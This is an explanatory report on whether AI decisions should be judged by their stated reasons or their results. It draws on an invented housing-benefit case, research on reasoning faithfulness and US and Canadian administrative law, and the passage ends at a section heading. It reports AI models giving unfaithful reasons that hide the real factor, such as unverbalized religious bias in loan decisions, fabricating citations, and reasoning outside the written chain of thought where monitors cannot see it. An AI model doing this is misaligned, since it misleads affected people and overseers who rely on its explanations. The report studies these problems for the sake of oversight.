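# Should AI decisions be judged by their stated reasons or by their outcomes?

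## What does it mean to judge an AI decision by its reasons or by its result?

An AI system that makes a decision can usually give a reason for it, and the reason can be bad even when the decision is correct. The reason may be mistaken, made up, or true but not what led the system to its decision. An overseer, which may be a person, an institution or another program, then has to accept or reject the decision. Under reason-bound review, the overseer accepts a decision only if the reasons given with it at the time are sound, while under outcome-based review, the overseer accepts it if its result is right, whatever the reasons. American law uses both rules. As Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an appellate court may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons. But a court reviewing a government agency may uphold the agency only on the grounds it relied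 on when it acted, which lawyers call the *Chenery* rule.

### One correct refusal, three bad reasons

In an invented case, a city uses an AI system to decide applications for a housing benefit. By law, only households earning less than $38,000 a year qualify. The system correctly refuses an applicant who earns $42,000 and writes them a letter giving its reason.

In the deadline version of the story, the letter gives a missed filing deadline as the reason, but the application arrived a week early. In the postcode version, the letter cites the applicant's income, which is over the limit, but the system refused because of the postcode. It would have approved the application with the same income and a different postcode. In the regulation version, the letter cites a regulation that does not exist.

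A system's stated reason is the explanation it gives for its output, whether before or after the output. The deadline version has a wrong reason, meaning one that contains a false claim or does not support the result. The postcode version has an unfaithful reason, meaning one that would justify the result but did not produce it. The regulation version has fabricated support, meaning any source, case, study or finding that does not exist or does not contain what the system attributes to it. Fabricated support is a false claim, so the regulation version has a wrong reason too, but a separate term is useful because an overseer who knows nothing about housing law can catch the fabrication by looking up the regulation.

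*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely parallels the postcode version. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, acted as a loan officer on pairs of synthetic applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application because it considered the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, then approved the other because it said good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in neither decision. The paper calls a factor an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would and the model seldom cites it when the decision changes. The effect was small, with applicants from minority religions approved 3.7 percentage points more often. The experiment does not show that the debt ratio played no part. It probably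 did play a part, and religion decided the close cases. Many unfaithful reasons are likely to be partly true in this way.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) compares opaque AI decisions to pretext, the legal term for a stated reason that hides the real one. The comparison fits in that an AI's stated reason can differ from its actual one. It fits less well if pretext implies that an official knowingly conceals the real reason, since a model can omit a factor without intending to deceive. Arcuschin and colleagues hold that the omission undermines oversight with or without that intent.

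### The four combinations

A result can be right or wrong, and the reason given for it can be sound or unsound. Here "unsound" means wrong, unfaithful or fabricated.

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | The applicant is over the limit, the letter cites income, and income drove the refusal | The deadline, postcode and regulation versions |
| **Wrong result** | The refusal follows from the file, but an employer had overstated the applicant's pay | The system refuses an eligible applicant over a deadline the applicant met |

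The dispute is about decisions that reach the right result for an unsound reason. Nobody objects to a correct refusal made for a good reason or would keep a wrong one on a question this simple.

True premises that really support a conclusion do not lead to a false one, so a sound reason can accompany a wrong result only if "sound" means something weaker than perfect, roughly that the reason is correct on the evidence the system had. The overstated pay in the table is an example, because nothing in the file would have revealed it. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring the arguments that models write, lists ways a high-scoring argument can end in a wrong answer: outdated knowledge, an arithmetic slip in the last step, or correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice from a list. Each of these arguments contains a mistake somewhere, but it scores high because most of it is well built.

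A sound explanation can still be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with net assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. A language model given the rules and the application explained the refusal by the assets alone. That explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but a family that acted on it by reducing its assets and reapplying would be refused again because of the home. The explanation is adequate for judging whether the refusal should stand, because one sufficient ground is enough. It fails Arunkumar V's test, which is whether changing the things the explanation cites could change the decision.

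Bad reasoning produces right answers often enough to matter. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning that models had written about supplied documents. In a test set chosen to be hard to judge, about half of the reasoning with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. In school arithmetic, some students asked for (−8) − (−5) reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the answer is negative, so they write −3. That is correct, but as *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) points out, the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). A teacher who marks only the answer gives full credit for a misunderstanding of double negatives, though the misunderstanding does no harm here if the teacher only needed the number.

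### Wrong and unfaithful are separate defects

A stated reason can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports how the system decided, and still be wrong. Suppose the benefit system misread the date stamp on the application and refused it for lateness. The letter about the deadline then gives the system's actual reason for the refusal, but that reason is mistaken. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise note that a model can make a wrong prediction and still give a faithful account of its reasoning.

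A reason can also be valid but unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal computation of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

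Researchers use "faithfulness" in more than one sense, which can be confusing. Pham and colleagues distinguish "process faithfulness", whether written reasoning reflects how the model decided, from "context faithfulness", whether the source documents support each step. A step can have either one without the other. In this report, "faithfulness" means only process faithfulness, and a step that the source documents don't support is called a wrong reason.

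The two defects need different checks. An overseer can test the deadline claim against the file, but reading the file won't expose the role of the postcode, because everything in that letter is true. The overseer would have to examine the system itself, for instance by changing the postcode and running the application again. Even that evidence is indirect, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process and must rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, or react to a missing comma, which makes a single before-and-after comparison weak evidence. The loan experiment avoided part of this problem by using up to 2,500 applications per factor.

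Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, would want a government AI tool to use the evidence accurately, explain its decisions in enough detail that someone could in theory replicate them, and give explanations that match the process it actually followed. Ping bases the last requirement on the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact justification. This is a high standard, and it isn't clear that human officials meet it, since nobody can inspect their thinking either. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, thinks AI research may eventually allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human administrators.

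### Where a model's stated reason comes from

The systems at issue are mostly language models. Developers do not write their rules by hand but train them on large amounts of text, and the finished model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe the process as one function applied over and over. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $M$ is the model, then

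$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "add to the end". At each step the model reads everything so far and adds one token. Nothing carries over from step to step except the text.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It improves answers on hard problems because the model can do only a limited amount of computation at each step, and writing down intermediate results lets later steps build on earlier ones. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. This person would write down partial results, leave out the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use private abbreviations. The person could not solve the problem without the writing, but someone reading it could still misunderstand how they solved it.

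An explanation written afterwards has a different relation to the answer. With a chain of thought, the model first produces a reasoning text $t$ from the input $x$, then an answer $y$ from both, which *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on telecoms networks, writes as

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

The answer depends on $t$, so the reasoning can help cause it. When the explanation comes after the answer, the answer is already fixed and the explanation only has to fit it. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes the requested explanation as just one more run of the model. In the housing case, reasoning written before the refusal could have changed the decision, but the letter could not.

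Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may in effect have fixed the answer before writing any of it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer. One test is to replace the chain of thought with dots, or with misleading reasoning, and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. Such cases may become more common. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, finds that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

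Outside overseers may not see the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give customers summaries instead of the original text, while Anthropic's can show the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and the settings. An overseer may therefore be reading only a summary of the system's reasoning.

The same tendency to always produce a next word helps to explain invented regulations. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default when it lacks information, and that recognizing a familiar name switches this default off. Sometimes the default switches off even though Claude knows nothing beyond the name, and Claude then writes something plausible but false. When the researchers switched the default off artificially, Claude claimed that Michael Batkin, whose name it did not know, plays chess. A regulation number in a familiar format could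 perhaps cause the same error, though the experiment used people's names.

### Three decisions for the overseer

The question "Should the overseer reject this?" combines three decisions: whether to accept this one refusal, whether the city should keep using the system, and, if the overseer has a say in how developers build it, what training should reward. The answers can differ. For example, the city could let the refusal in the deadline version stand, because the applicant is over the limit and a new decision would also be a refusal, but still suspend the system because it cannot read a date stamp.

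The decisions also call for different evidence. For the single refusal, the applicant's file may be enough. For continued use, the overseer needs to know how the system behaves across many files. Caputo argues that audits of a whole system have an advantage here, because one evaluation can often serve for many decisions, while case-by-case review takes more work with every case. Government evaluators already divide the work by stage. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists audits before a model's release, monitoring during use, and investigation after something goes wrong.

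Developers can train a model with outcome supervision, which rewards only its final answer, or process supervision, which rewards the quality of its reasoning steps. Levy and colleagues observe that when training optimizes the final answer alone, nothing constrains the written reasoning except its usefulness in reaching that answer. A developer who then reads that reasoning as an explanation is relying on it to show how the model reached its answer, which the training never rewarded.

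### Questions with one right answer, and questions without

Whether an applicant meets the income limit has one right answer, given the facts and the rule, and an overseer can work it out from a payslip without reading the letter. So the overseer can call the refusal correct while calling its reason bad.

Suppose the city also has a hardship fund, which it may use to help families over the income limit if a refusal would leave them in serious difficulty. These grants are discretionary, so two careful officials could read the same file and disagree without either making a mistake. If the system refuses a grant because it wrongly finds that the applicant missed a deadline, the overseer cannot reply that the result was right anyway, because nobody has yet weighed the hardship. The overseer could weigh it now, but that would be a new decision by someone else.

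The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) draws much the same line, holding that a court may not make a judgment that only the agency may make and has not made. The case concerned powers that Congress had given to an agency, so its reasoning applies to AI systems only by analogy. The line seems to matter within the law as well. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, an advocacy group's commentary, reads a recent appeals court opinion as suggesting that the *Chenery* rule may not cover pure questions of what a statute means.

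Many real decisions involve both kinds of question. Under the public housing rules that Arunkumar V used, a family is ineligible if its assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home "suitable for occupancy". The first test is arithmetic once someone has valued the assets, but the second can take some judgment.

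## How does the law treat a right result reached for a wrong reason?

American law has different rules for lower courts, agencies and statutes. Courts can uphold a statute for a reason that no legislator had in mind. The *Chenery* rule for agencies is the strictest of the three, and it arose from a dispute over shares in a utility company.

### The *Chenery* cases

The Federal Water Service Corporation owned water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states. To reorganize, it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. By statute, the plan had to be "fair and equitable". The company's managers, among them C. T. Chenery, submitted four plans between 1937 and 1940. While the SEC considered them, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have turned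 preferred shares into common stock in a new company, leaving the managers with more than 10 percent of it. They had paid about $328,000 for shares that would then have a book value of about $1.16 million.

The SEC approved the plan only on condition that the managers give up these shares at cost plus 4 percent interest, while the other 6,000 preferred shareholders could convert theirs. The SEC conceded that the managers had been honest, had disclosed what they were doing and had paid a fair price. It imposed the condition because managers who run a reorganization are in a position like that of trustees, and it believed that courts had already forbidden people in that position to trade in the company's shares.

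In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the precedents and found no such prohibition. One concerned a scheme to cheat creditors, and two others concerned formal trustees, who hold property on someone else's behalf, not company managers. By then even the SEC conceded the legal point. Its lawyers argued instead that managers control the timing of a reorganization and have powers that no other shareholder has, so an agency with long experience of reorganizations could sensibly ban this kind of trading whether or not a particular purchase was fair.

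Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the Court's opinion, agreed that the SEC had the power to make that judgment but found that it had not done so. Its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", so the Court did not uphold the order.

This seems inconsistent with how appeals normally work, and Frankfurter addressed the point in the same opinion. Quoting *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), he said that an appellate court must affirm a correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason", because it would be wasteful to send the case back just for the lower court to reinstate the same decision. But he pointed out that this rule has always had a limit. If a judgment depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, and no jury has decided it, the appellate court cannot decide it instead. He applied the same limit to policy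 judgments that Congress had assigned to an agency.

Justice Hugo Black and two colleagues dissented. Black thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough, and that the Court was merely requiring the agency "to use more words". He wrote that the SEC could now change the form of its decision, but that it was hard to imagine what the new words would add.

He was right about what would happen next. The managers applied for the same treatment as other shareholders, and in 1945 the SEC refused again. This time it relied on the statute and its own experience. It explained that managers can influence the market price of a company's shares during a reorganization and are well placed to learn early what the SEC thinks of a plan. Managers buying shares have a motive to use those advantages to keep the price low. Since it would be practically impossible to prove that nobody had been harmed, the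 SEC saw no point in distinguishing between managers with good and bad intentions.

In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this order. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier, wrote for the majority. He explained that the first ruling had rejected only the SEC's reasons and had left open whether better ones could support the same result. He added that an agency must state its reasons clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them, a requirement that later courts often cite.

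Justice Robert Jackson protested that the Court was upholding the same order it had recently struck down, although neither the evidence nor the law had changed. He mocked the majority's deference to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". He thought the decision reduced judicial review to "a hopeless formality". Frankfurter, who wrote the 1943 opinion, joined Jackson's dissent.

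In much of his dissent, Jackson objects that the managers' purchases had broken no law or regulation when they made them. That objection would stand even if the SEC's reasons had been flawless from the start. His complaint about the identical result is harder to assess. An agency that reconsiders honestly may well reach the same result, but so may one that only looks for a better way to defend what it has already done, and both could write the same opinion. The 1947 ruling required a new decision with adequate reasons, which the SEC had produced, but it provided no way to tell the two kinds of agency apart.

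### Statutes and trial judgments

Courts are much more generous to legislatures. In 1984 Congress required cable television systems to obtain local franchises but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership and did not use public rights-of-way. Some companies put a satellite dish on one building and ran wires to neighboring buildings. They needed a franchise only if the buildings had different owners. Several of these companies argued that this distinction was irrational and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

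An appeals court could not think of a reason for a law to treat cable systems differently depending on whether the buildings they linked had one owner or several, so it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates cable systems, to supply one. The FCC replied that it knew of no good reason apart from what one of the judges had already suggested. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), and Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, gave reasons of his own. Tenants with a single landlord might have more bargaining power against a cable operator, because the landlord could negotiate for all of them. Where several owners shared a block, the first operator to install a dish could reach the other buildings for the cost of a few feet of cable, which might give it a monopoly that needed regulating.

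For Thomas, it was enough that the assumptions behind these reasons were arguable. He did not claim that they were true or that Congress had thought of either reason. Under this test, a statute stands if any "reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it. What actually motivated Congress is "constitutionally irrelevant" because, according to the Supreme Court, a legislature does not have to give reasons for its statutes. The test does not apply to laws that burden fundamental rights or draw suspect distinctions, such as those based on race.

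Justice John Paul Stevens voted for the same result but called the test "tantamount to no review at all", because one can think of a possible reason for almost any law. He wanted a reason that a court could fairly presume Congress had, and he proposed respect for owners' freedom to use their own property. The FCC had not mentioned that reason either.

Trial judgments fall between statutes and agency orders. Suppose a judge dismisses a claim because the contract was void. The appellate court thinks the contract was valid, but the record shows that the plaintiff sued a year after the deadline, and nobody disputes this. The court can affirm on that ground even though the judge never mentioned it. If the parties dispute the date and a jury would have to settle it, the court cannot affirm on that ground. So an appellate court may replace a trial judge's reasons, but only with a ground that the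 record supports, not one that is merely conceivable.

### How courts apply the rule to agencies

The Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962) concerned an agency that gave hardly any reason for its choice, whereas the SEC's first order in *Chenery* had rested on a wrong one. In 1956 a labor union organized a boycott of some small trucking companies in Nebraska, and larger truckers began refusing to exchange freight with them. The small companies formed a new carrier and applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated trucking, for permission to run long-distance routes. The Commission could have ordered the large truckers to stop refusing freight. It licensed the new carrier instead, and said only that the existence of other remedies did not alter the situation.

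In court, the Commission's lawyers argued that an order to the large truckers would not have worked. Justice Byron White replied that "the Commission did not so find". Courts may not accept "appellate counsel's *post hoc* rationalizations for agency action", meaning reasons that lawyers think of after the agency has acted. White also wrote that the evidence did not support the lawyers' theory, so the case would probably have come out the same way without the rule against late reasons, for which it is now famous.

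An agency's explanation can also fail because of what it leaves out. In 1977 the federal car safety agency required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It withdrew the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. Manufacturers planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently, so the agency no longer believed that the benefits would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

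Even if everything in that explanation was true, the decision could still be poorly reasoned, because the agency did not address the option of simply requiring airbags. An appeals court faulted the agency for this, among other things, and the Supreme Court also found the explanation inadequate. As Justice White wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. A court may not make up for these failures with its own reasons, but it may uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's thinking. It is not always obvious whether a judge is following the agency's thinking or improving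 it, so a sympathetic judge has some leeway.

The Supreme Court's *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) shows how strictly the rule can apply even when the evidence against someone looks strong. Harry Calcutt ran a bank in Michigan. Its largest borrowers, a group of family businesses, owed it $38 million and stopped paying. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, concluded that he had mishandled the loans and then hidden the problem. It barred him from banking and fined him $125,000.

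The FDIC had to show that Calcutt's misconduct harmed the bank. The agency counted three harms: $30,000 that the bank wrote off on one loan, $6.4 million of losses on other loans, and the cost of investigators, auditors and lawyers. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the FDIC had used too loose a test of causation. Under the correct test, Calcutt was responsible for the $30,000 but only for part of the $6.4 million, and the professional fees did not count as harm. The court still upheld the penalties by two votes to one, because it thought the remaining evidence was sufficient.

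The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. Howe (2023), in *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order*, reports that even the government agreed that the case should go back. The FDIC had never considered whether a harm so much smaller deserved a lifetime ban, and the Sixth Circuit could not consider that question for it. The Court recognized an exception for cases where there is no doubt what the agency would do next, for instance because the law requires a particular result. It described the exception as narrow and said it does not cover a choice of penalty. In practice lower courts go somewhat further, and according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, they excuse some agency errors despite *Chenery* to avoid sending cases back pointlessly.

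In January 2026 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dealt with a department that changed its reason once it was in court. A hospital had reported a doctor, who sued under the name John Doe, to a national database. Doe asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider its refusal to remove the report, and sent documents he had obtained in other lawsuits. The department answered that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review", although its own guidebook indicated that he was eligible. In court the department said that it had examined his documents and found nothing to justify reopening the case.

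In *John Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Oldham (2026) refused to consider the new account. He wrote that the court's analysis "begins and ends" with the ground the department had stated at the time. He did not find the new account false. Someone at the department may really have read the documents and thought them worthless, in which case the refusal was reasonable and only the letter was bad. Under the *Chenery* rule, that would make no difference. Judge Catharina Haynes dissented in part on procedural grounds, because Doe had argued his case in the trial court without a lawyer and she wanted that court to hear his lawyers' fuller arguments first.

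### When an adequate reason is not the real one

In all of these cases the court assumed that the agency meant what it said, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court did not. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

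This reason was adequate in itself. The Census Bureau had warned that the question would keep some households from responding and had recommended using existing government records, but Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that Ross could reasonably weigh the evidence differently. If the Court had looked only at the stated reason and the evidence for it, the question would have stayed on the census.

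Documents from the litigation showed that Ross had begun looking into a citizenship question soon after he took office in early 2017, and nothing suggested that he was then thinking about voting rights. His staff looked for another department to request the data. They asked an immigration office in the Department of Justice and then the Department of Homeland Security, but both declined. The Justice Department made the request after Ross spoke to the Attorney General. Roberts wrote that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the matter back, and the government soon dropped the question.

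This was pretext, but Roberts limited the ruling. Officials often take office with policies already in mind, and a court may not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones. It normally may not look beyond the agency's own record of the decision without strong evidence of bad faith. Thomas, who wrote *Beach*, dissented, objecting that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. That seems correct, and it suggests that successful pretext claims will remain rare.

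### Reasons that come too late

*Burlington* had stopped lawyers from supplying reasons in court, but it was less clear whether the agency itself could add reasons after its decision. The Supreme Court considered that question in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020).

In 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a program that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Duke relied on the Attorney General's opinion that the program was illegal. A federal judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum defending it. She included policy reasons that Duke had not given, among them that the department should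 end the program even if it was legal.

By five votes to four, the Court declined to consider the new reasons. Roberts wrote that the department could either explain Duke's original reasoning more fully or make a new decision and give any reasons it liked. Nielsen had chosen to stand by the old decision, so she was limited to the old reasons. The Court found those inadequate, though nobody disputed that the department had the power to end the program. The Attorney General had objected mainly to the benefits that came with the program, such as work permits, and Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them. She had also not considered the people who had arranged their lives around the program.

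Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ban on late reasons applies to lawyers in a courtroom, not to the head of an agency, as Nielsen was. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Kavanaugh's point has some merit, because Nielsen had the authority to make the judgment that her memorandum described. But she could have avoided the problem by issuing a new decision, much as the SEC had done in 1945.

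### Justified, not merely justifiable

Canada has a similar rule. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. Almost everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The Registrar of Citizenship applied the exception and canceled his citizenship certificate. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the decision was unreasonable. The exception was meant for the families of people with diplomatic immunity, which his parents did not have, and the Registrar had not addressed the evidence for that reading.

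The judgment also set out how Canadian courts should review official decisions. Earlier cases had allowed judges to consider reasons that an official could have offered. The Court now ruled that where the law requires reasons, the official must have justified the result in the reasons given to the people it affects. A judge may read those reasons in light of the record, but may not ignore a serious flaw in them and uphold the result on some better basis. Where the law does not require reasons, the judge must rely on the record and the result.

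The Canadian rule is broader than the American one in at least one respect. Vavilov's case was about what a statute meant, and *Chenery* may not cover that kind of question.

### Which rule deals with which defect

No court has ruled on anything like the invented housing letters, so these cases can be applied to them only by analogy. The analogy does show that each defect requires its own kind of evidence.

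A court finds a wrong reason by comparing it with the law and the record, as in the first *Chenery* case and in *Calcutt*. The letters citing the missed deadline and the nonexistent regulation would both fail this comparison. The SEC's precedents are a fairly close parallel to that regulation, although they were real cases that did not establish the rule the SEC drew from them. But the refusal would probably stand, because the law bars anyone who earns more than $38,000, and the Court in *Calcutt* described an exception for required results. If the system had refused a discretionary hardship grant because of the same imaginary deadline, a court would have to send the decision back.

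For an unfaithful reason, the nearest doctrine is pretext, and the court needs evidence of how the decision was actually made. In the census case, this came from emails and other internal documents. The letter that cites income when the postcode drove the refusal could count as pretext if the doctrine does not require an intention to mislead. Roberts's opinion allows for unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one, so a partly true explanation, like the one in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment that cited debts and left out religion, might survive a challenge for pretext. Challenging it would then require a different law, such as a ban on religious discrimination in lending.

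A late reason is the easiest to identify, because the court only has to compare dates, as Oldham did, and need not find out whether the reason is true. But a test of dates would exclude too much if applied literally to AI systems, because the housing system writes every letter after it has decided, including the accurate ones. Human officials also tend to decide before they write down their reasons, and courts accept this as long as the reasons are issued with the decision. The closer equivalent of Nielsen's memorandum would be a new explanation that the system produces after the applicant has appealed.

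## Why are agencies held to their reasons when trial courts are not?

Under the *Chenery* rule, a court can set aside an agency's decision even if nobody has shown that the result was wrong. Judges and scholars defend the rule with several arguments, but not all of them support the same version of it. Some justify excluding only reasons that come from lawyers or judges, while others also justify excluding a reason that the head of the agency gives after the decision.

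### The choice belongs to the agency

Courts usually defend the rule on the ground that Congress gave the decision to the agency, not to courts. Congress left it to the SEC to judge whether a reorganization plan was fair, and the statute allowed more than one answer. Choosing among the answers means weighing risks and benefits, and a court that upholds the SEC for a reason the SEC never gave has to do that weighing itself. The Supreme Court has said that the rule keeps judges out of a "domain which Congress has set aside exclusively for the administrative agency".

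An appellate court can replace a trial judge's legal ground with another because it has at least as much authority over questions of law as the judge, but it has no authority over facts that a jury must decide. So the rules for agencies and trial courts may both come from the principle that reviewers can substitute their own reasons only on questions they have the authority to decide.

A court can uphold a choice without making it, which is a problem for this argument. When the Supreme Court thought of its own reasons for the cable television law, it asked only whether Congress could have had a reason, and left the choice with Congress. Courts could treat agencies the same way. A defender of *Chenery* can reply that Congress authorized the agency to reach a result by exercising judgment, so Congress did not authorize a result reached without that judgment. But that reply works only if delegated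 power comes with conditions, which needs a separate argument.

This explanation also does not cover Kirstjen Nielsen's late memorandum on DACA. She had the power to make the judgment in it, so a court that accepted her reasons would not have been making her choice for her.

### Power on condition of reasons

Stack argues that the Constitution itself imposes the condition. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else without limits. Courts now ask only whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a standard for the agency to follow. According to Stack, they once also asked whether the statute required the agency to state its grounds for using the power, and the Supreme Court treated an agency's failure to state them as a constitutional violation. That requirement is no longer part of constitutional doctrine, but Stack thinks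 courts still enforce it through the *Chenery* rule.

Congress may make binding rules without explaining them, but Stack argues that it may not pass that privilege on to agencies. On this view, when a statute gives an agency power and does not mention reasons, courts should read it as requiring the agency to state its grounds when it acts. A reason that someone thinks of later cannot meet that requirement. Stack prefers this account to the common view that the rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agencies. Congress passed that act after the 1943 decision, and it does not mention the rule.

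The legal scholar Richard Murphy (2012) argues in *Chenery Unmasked* that the Constitution requires none of this and that judges made the *Chenery* rule for practical purposes. Stack's account also cannot explain by itself why the SEC lost. The SEC's first order stated its grounds quite clearly, and although those grounds were wrong, a duty to state grounds does not require them to be sound. Stack needs the further premise that the rule also exists to prevent arbitrary decisions.

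### Reasons the public can judge

Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, offers a theory that does cover Nielsen. In its opening example, someone declines to visit an elderly relative in a nursing home. They deserve one reaction if they were afraid of infecting her and another if they wanted to stay home and watch television. Voters judge officials in the same way, so they need to know why the government acted as well as what it did. Courts already require agencies to explain themselves, and the explanation an agency prepares for a court affects what the public hears. Courts can therefore use this requirement to make officials give their reasons when people are paying attention.

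Eidelson, who was a lawyer for some of the people who challenged the end of DACA, uses it as his main example. When the Trump administration announced the decision in 2017, it insisted that the law left it no choice. By one account, President Trump "could not stand the thought of being seen as mean to defenseless kids". Nine months later, Nielsen wrote in a memorandum that she would end the program even if it was legal. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers for the following week and found no mention of the memorandum. If the Court had accepted it, the administration could have won with a policy reason that it had avoided giving in public.

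Justice Kavanaugh predicted that sending the case back would only cause delay, since the department could reissue Nielsen's reasons under a new title. Instead, the administration hesitated, then for the time being kept the program for people already in it. Eidelson takes this as a sign that having to take responsibility for the decision mattered. It probably did, although this is one case, in an election year, about an unusually popular group of immigrants.

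An obvious objection to this theory is that the public may pay no attention to agencies' reasons. Most people never hear of most agency decisions, and a voter has only one ballot every four years to judge them all. Eidelson concedes much of this, but replies that presidents care what people think of them even when no votes are at stake, and that courts could limit this kind of review to decisions of major public importance. That limit seems sensible, but it leaves most of the *Chenery* rule without support from this theory, because the rule also covers decisions whose reasons few voters will ever have a view on, such as the FDIC's decision to fine Harry Calcutt.

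### Careful decisions and reviewable ones

A more practical defense is that people think harder when they know they will have to defend their reasons. Officials who expect a court to hold them to their explanation will look for its weak points before they act, and in doing so they will sometimes find that the decision itself is a mistake. The ban on late reasons helps because officials who could repair an explanation afterwards would have less incentive to get it right the first time. Stack agrees that the rule gives agencies strong incentives to pay attention to their justifications.

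Reviewing agencies' reasons also places a heavy burden on them. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, complain that over fifty years the courts, with help from Congress and presidents, made it increasingly burdensome for agencies to issue rules. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, go further, arguing that full deliberation is often the wrong goal. Because agencies are short of time, information and money, they can rationally make decisions in a way that would look arbitrary under ideal conditions. For example, an agency might reasonably stop studying a small risk when another year of study would cost more than a mistake.

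It is also unclear how much requiring reasons improves agencies' decisions. Stack observes that agencies devote tremendous resources to their explanations, yet an inadequate explanation remains one of the most common reasons courts send decisions back. Agencies may still reason badly, or judges may ask for more as explanations get longer. Some of the effort must also go into making decisions look defensible, as Justice Jackson suspected of the SEC in 1947.

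The remaining argument is that judges need to know an agency's reasons to review its decision. A judge cannot redo an engineer's estimate of how many lives airbags will save, but can check whether the agency considered the evidence and whether its conclusion follows. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes in *PTAB Decisions May Face Chenery Attacks* that the 1943 opinion relied partly on this argument that courts can review a decision properly only if the agency has "clearly disclosed" its grounds.

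Stack doubts that courts need stated reasons to review a decision, because they review statutes and trial judgments without being limited to the reasons given for them. The comparison with trial judgments may not hold, since judges are trained to redo another judge's ruling on a contract but not an estimate of crash deaths. A better objection is that the argument supports requiring agencies to give clear reasons, but not requiring them to give those reasons when they make the decision. A court can check an expert's explanation as easily during review as it could have a year earlier.

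### Murphy's case against a flat ban

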